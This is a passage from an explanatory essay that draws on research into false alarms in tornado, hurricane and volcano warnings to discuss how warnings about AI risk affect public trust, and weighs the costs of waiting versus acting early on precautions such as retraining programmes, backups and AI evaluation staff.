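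Deaths and injuries are harder evidence than survey answers. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Spann, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, who had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in the 2011 tornadoes, when almost 80% of local warnings were false. Forecasters have issued fewer false alarms since then, but they also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to shelter.

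The time and effort of responding probably matter too. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, while an evacuation can take days. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of research on whether people tire of precautions, cites many reports that people stopped evacuating after repeated false alarms about wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. But Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no such effect. False alarms probably do some harm, but not enough to make people ignore every later warning.

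The wording of a warning can reduce the harm from false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when these included a probability. Lim and colleagues add that issuing fewer false alarms made no significant difference in the same research. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a study of volcano warnings, concludes that people stop complying mostly when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of higher risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

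People tolerate tornado warnings largely because one agency issues them, each covers a small area, and people know within an hour or so whether the tornado came. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people, cover the whole world and seldom have an end date, so nobody announces that the danger has passed. When one person's deadline passes without the predicted event, the public may trust other forecasters less, even those who never shared that deadline. A warning with a probability and a date would probably reduce trust less if nothing happened, although nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

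### The cost of waiting

Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", argues that governments will act too late if they wait for certainty about AI. Sarma and colleagues agree that waiting for experts to agree won't work, because they may go on disagreeing until events show who was right. Military planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how probable it is. If AI suddenly displaced many workers, governments would need money for unemployment benefits and enough places in retraining programmes, which take years to legislate and set up.

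Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against acting too early. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They add that people can cite a possible catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending. The volcano study's examples tend to support acting early. Later reviewers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified even though no eruption followed, while the failures to warn people at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 have drawn lasting criticism.

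Korinek's argument is strongest for precautions that take a long time to build and stay useful whether the shock comes in 2027 or 2037, such as tested backups, staff who can evaluate AI systems and a benefits office that can handle a surge in claims. The argument is weakest for expensive precautions that soon expire. A company that stops hiring for the first quarter because of a 3% risk will probably have to make the same decision in April, with equally little evidence.

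For everything in between, whether to wait for a sign depends on whether it would give enough notice to complete the response. A bank that can cut its lending to data-centre builders within a week can wait for a missed payment, but a hospital that needs three months to install and test offline copies of its records has to start before the first reports of an attack.
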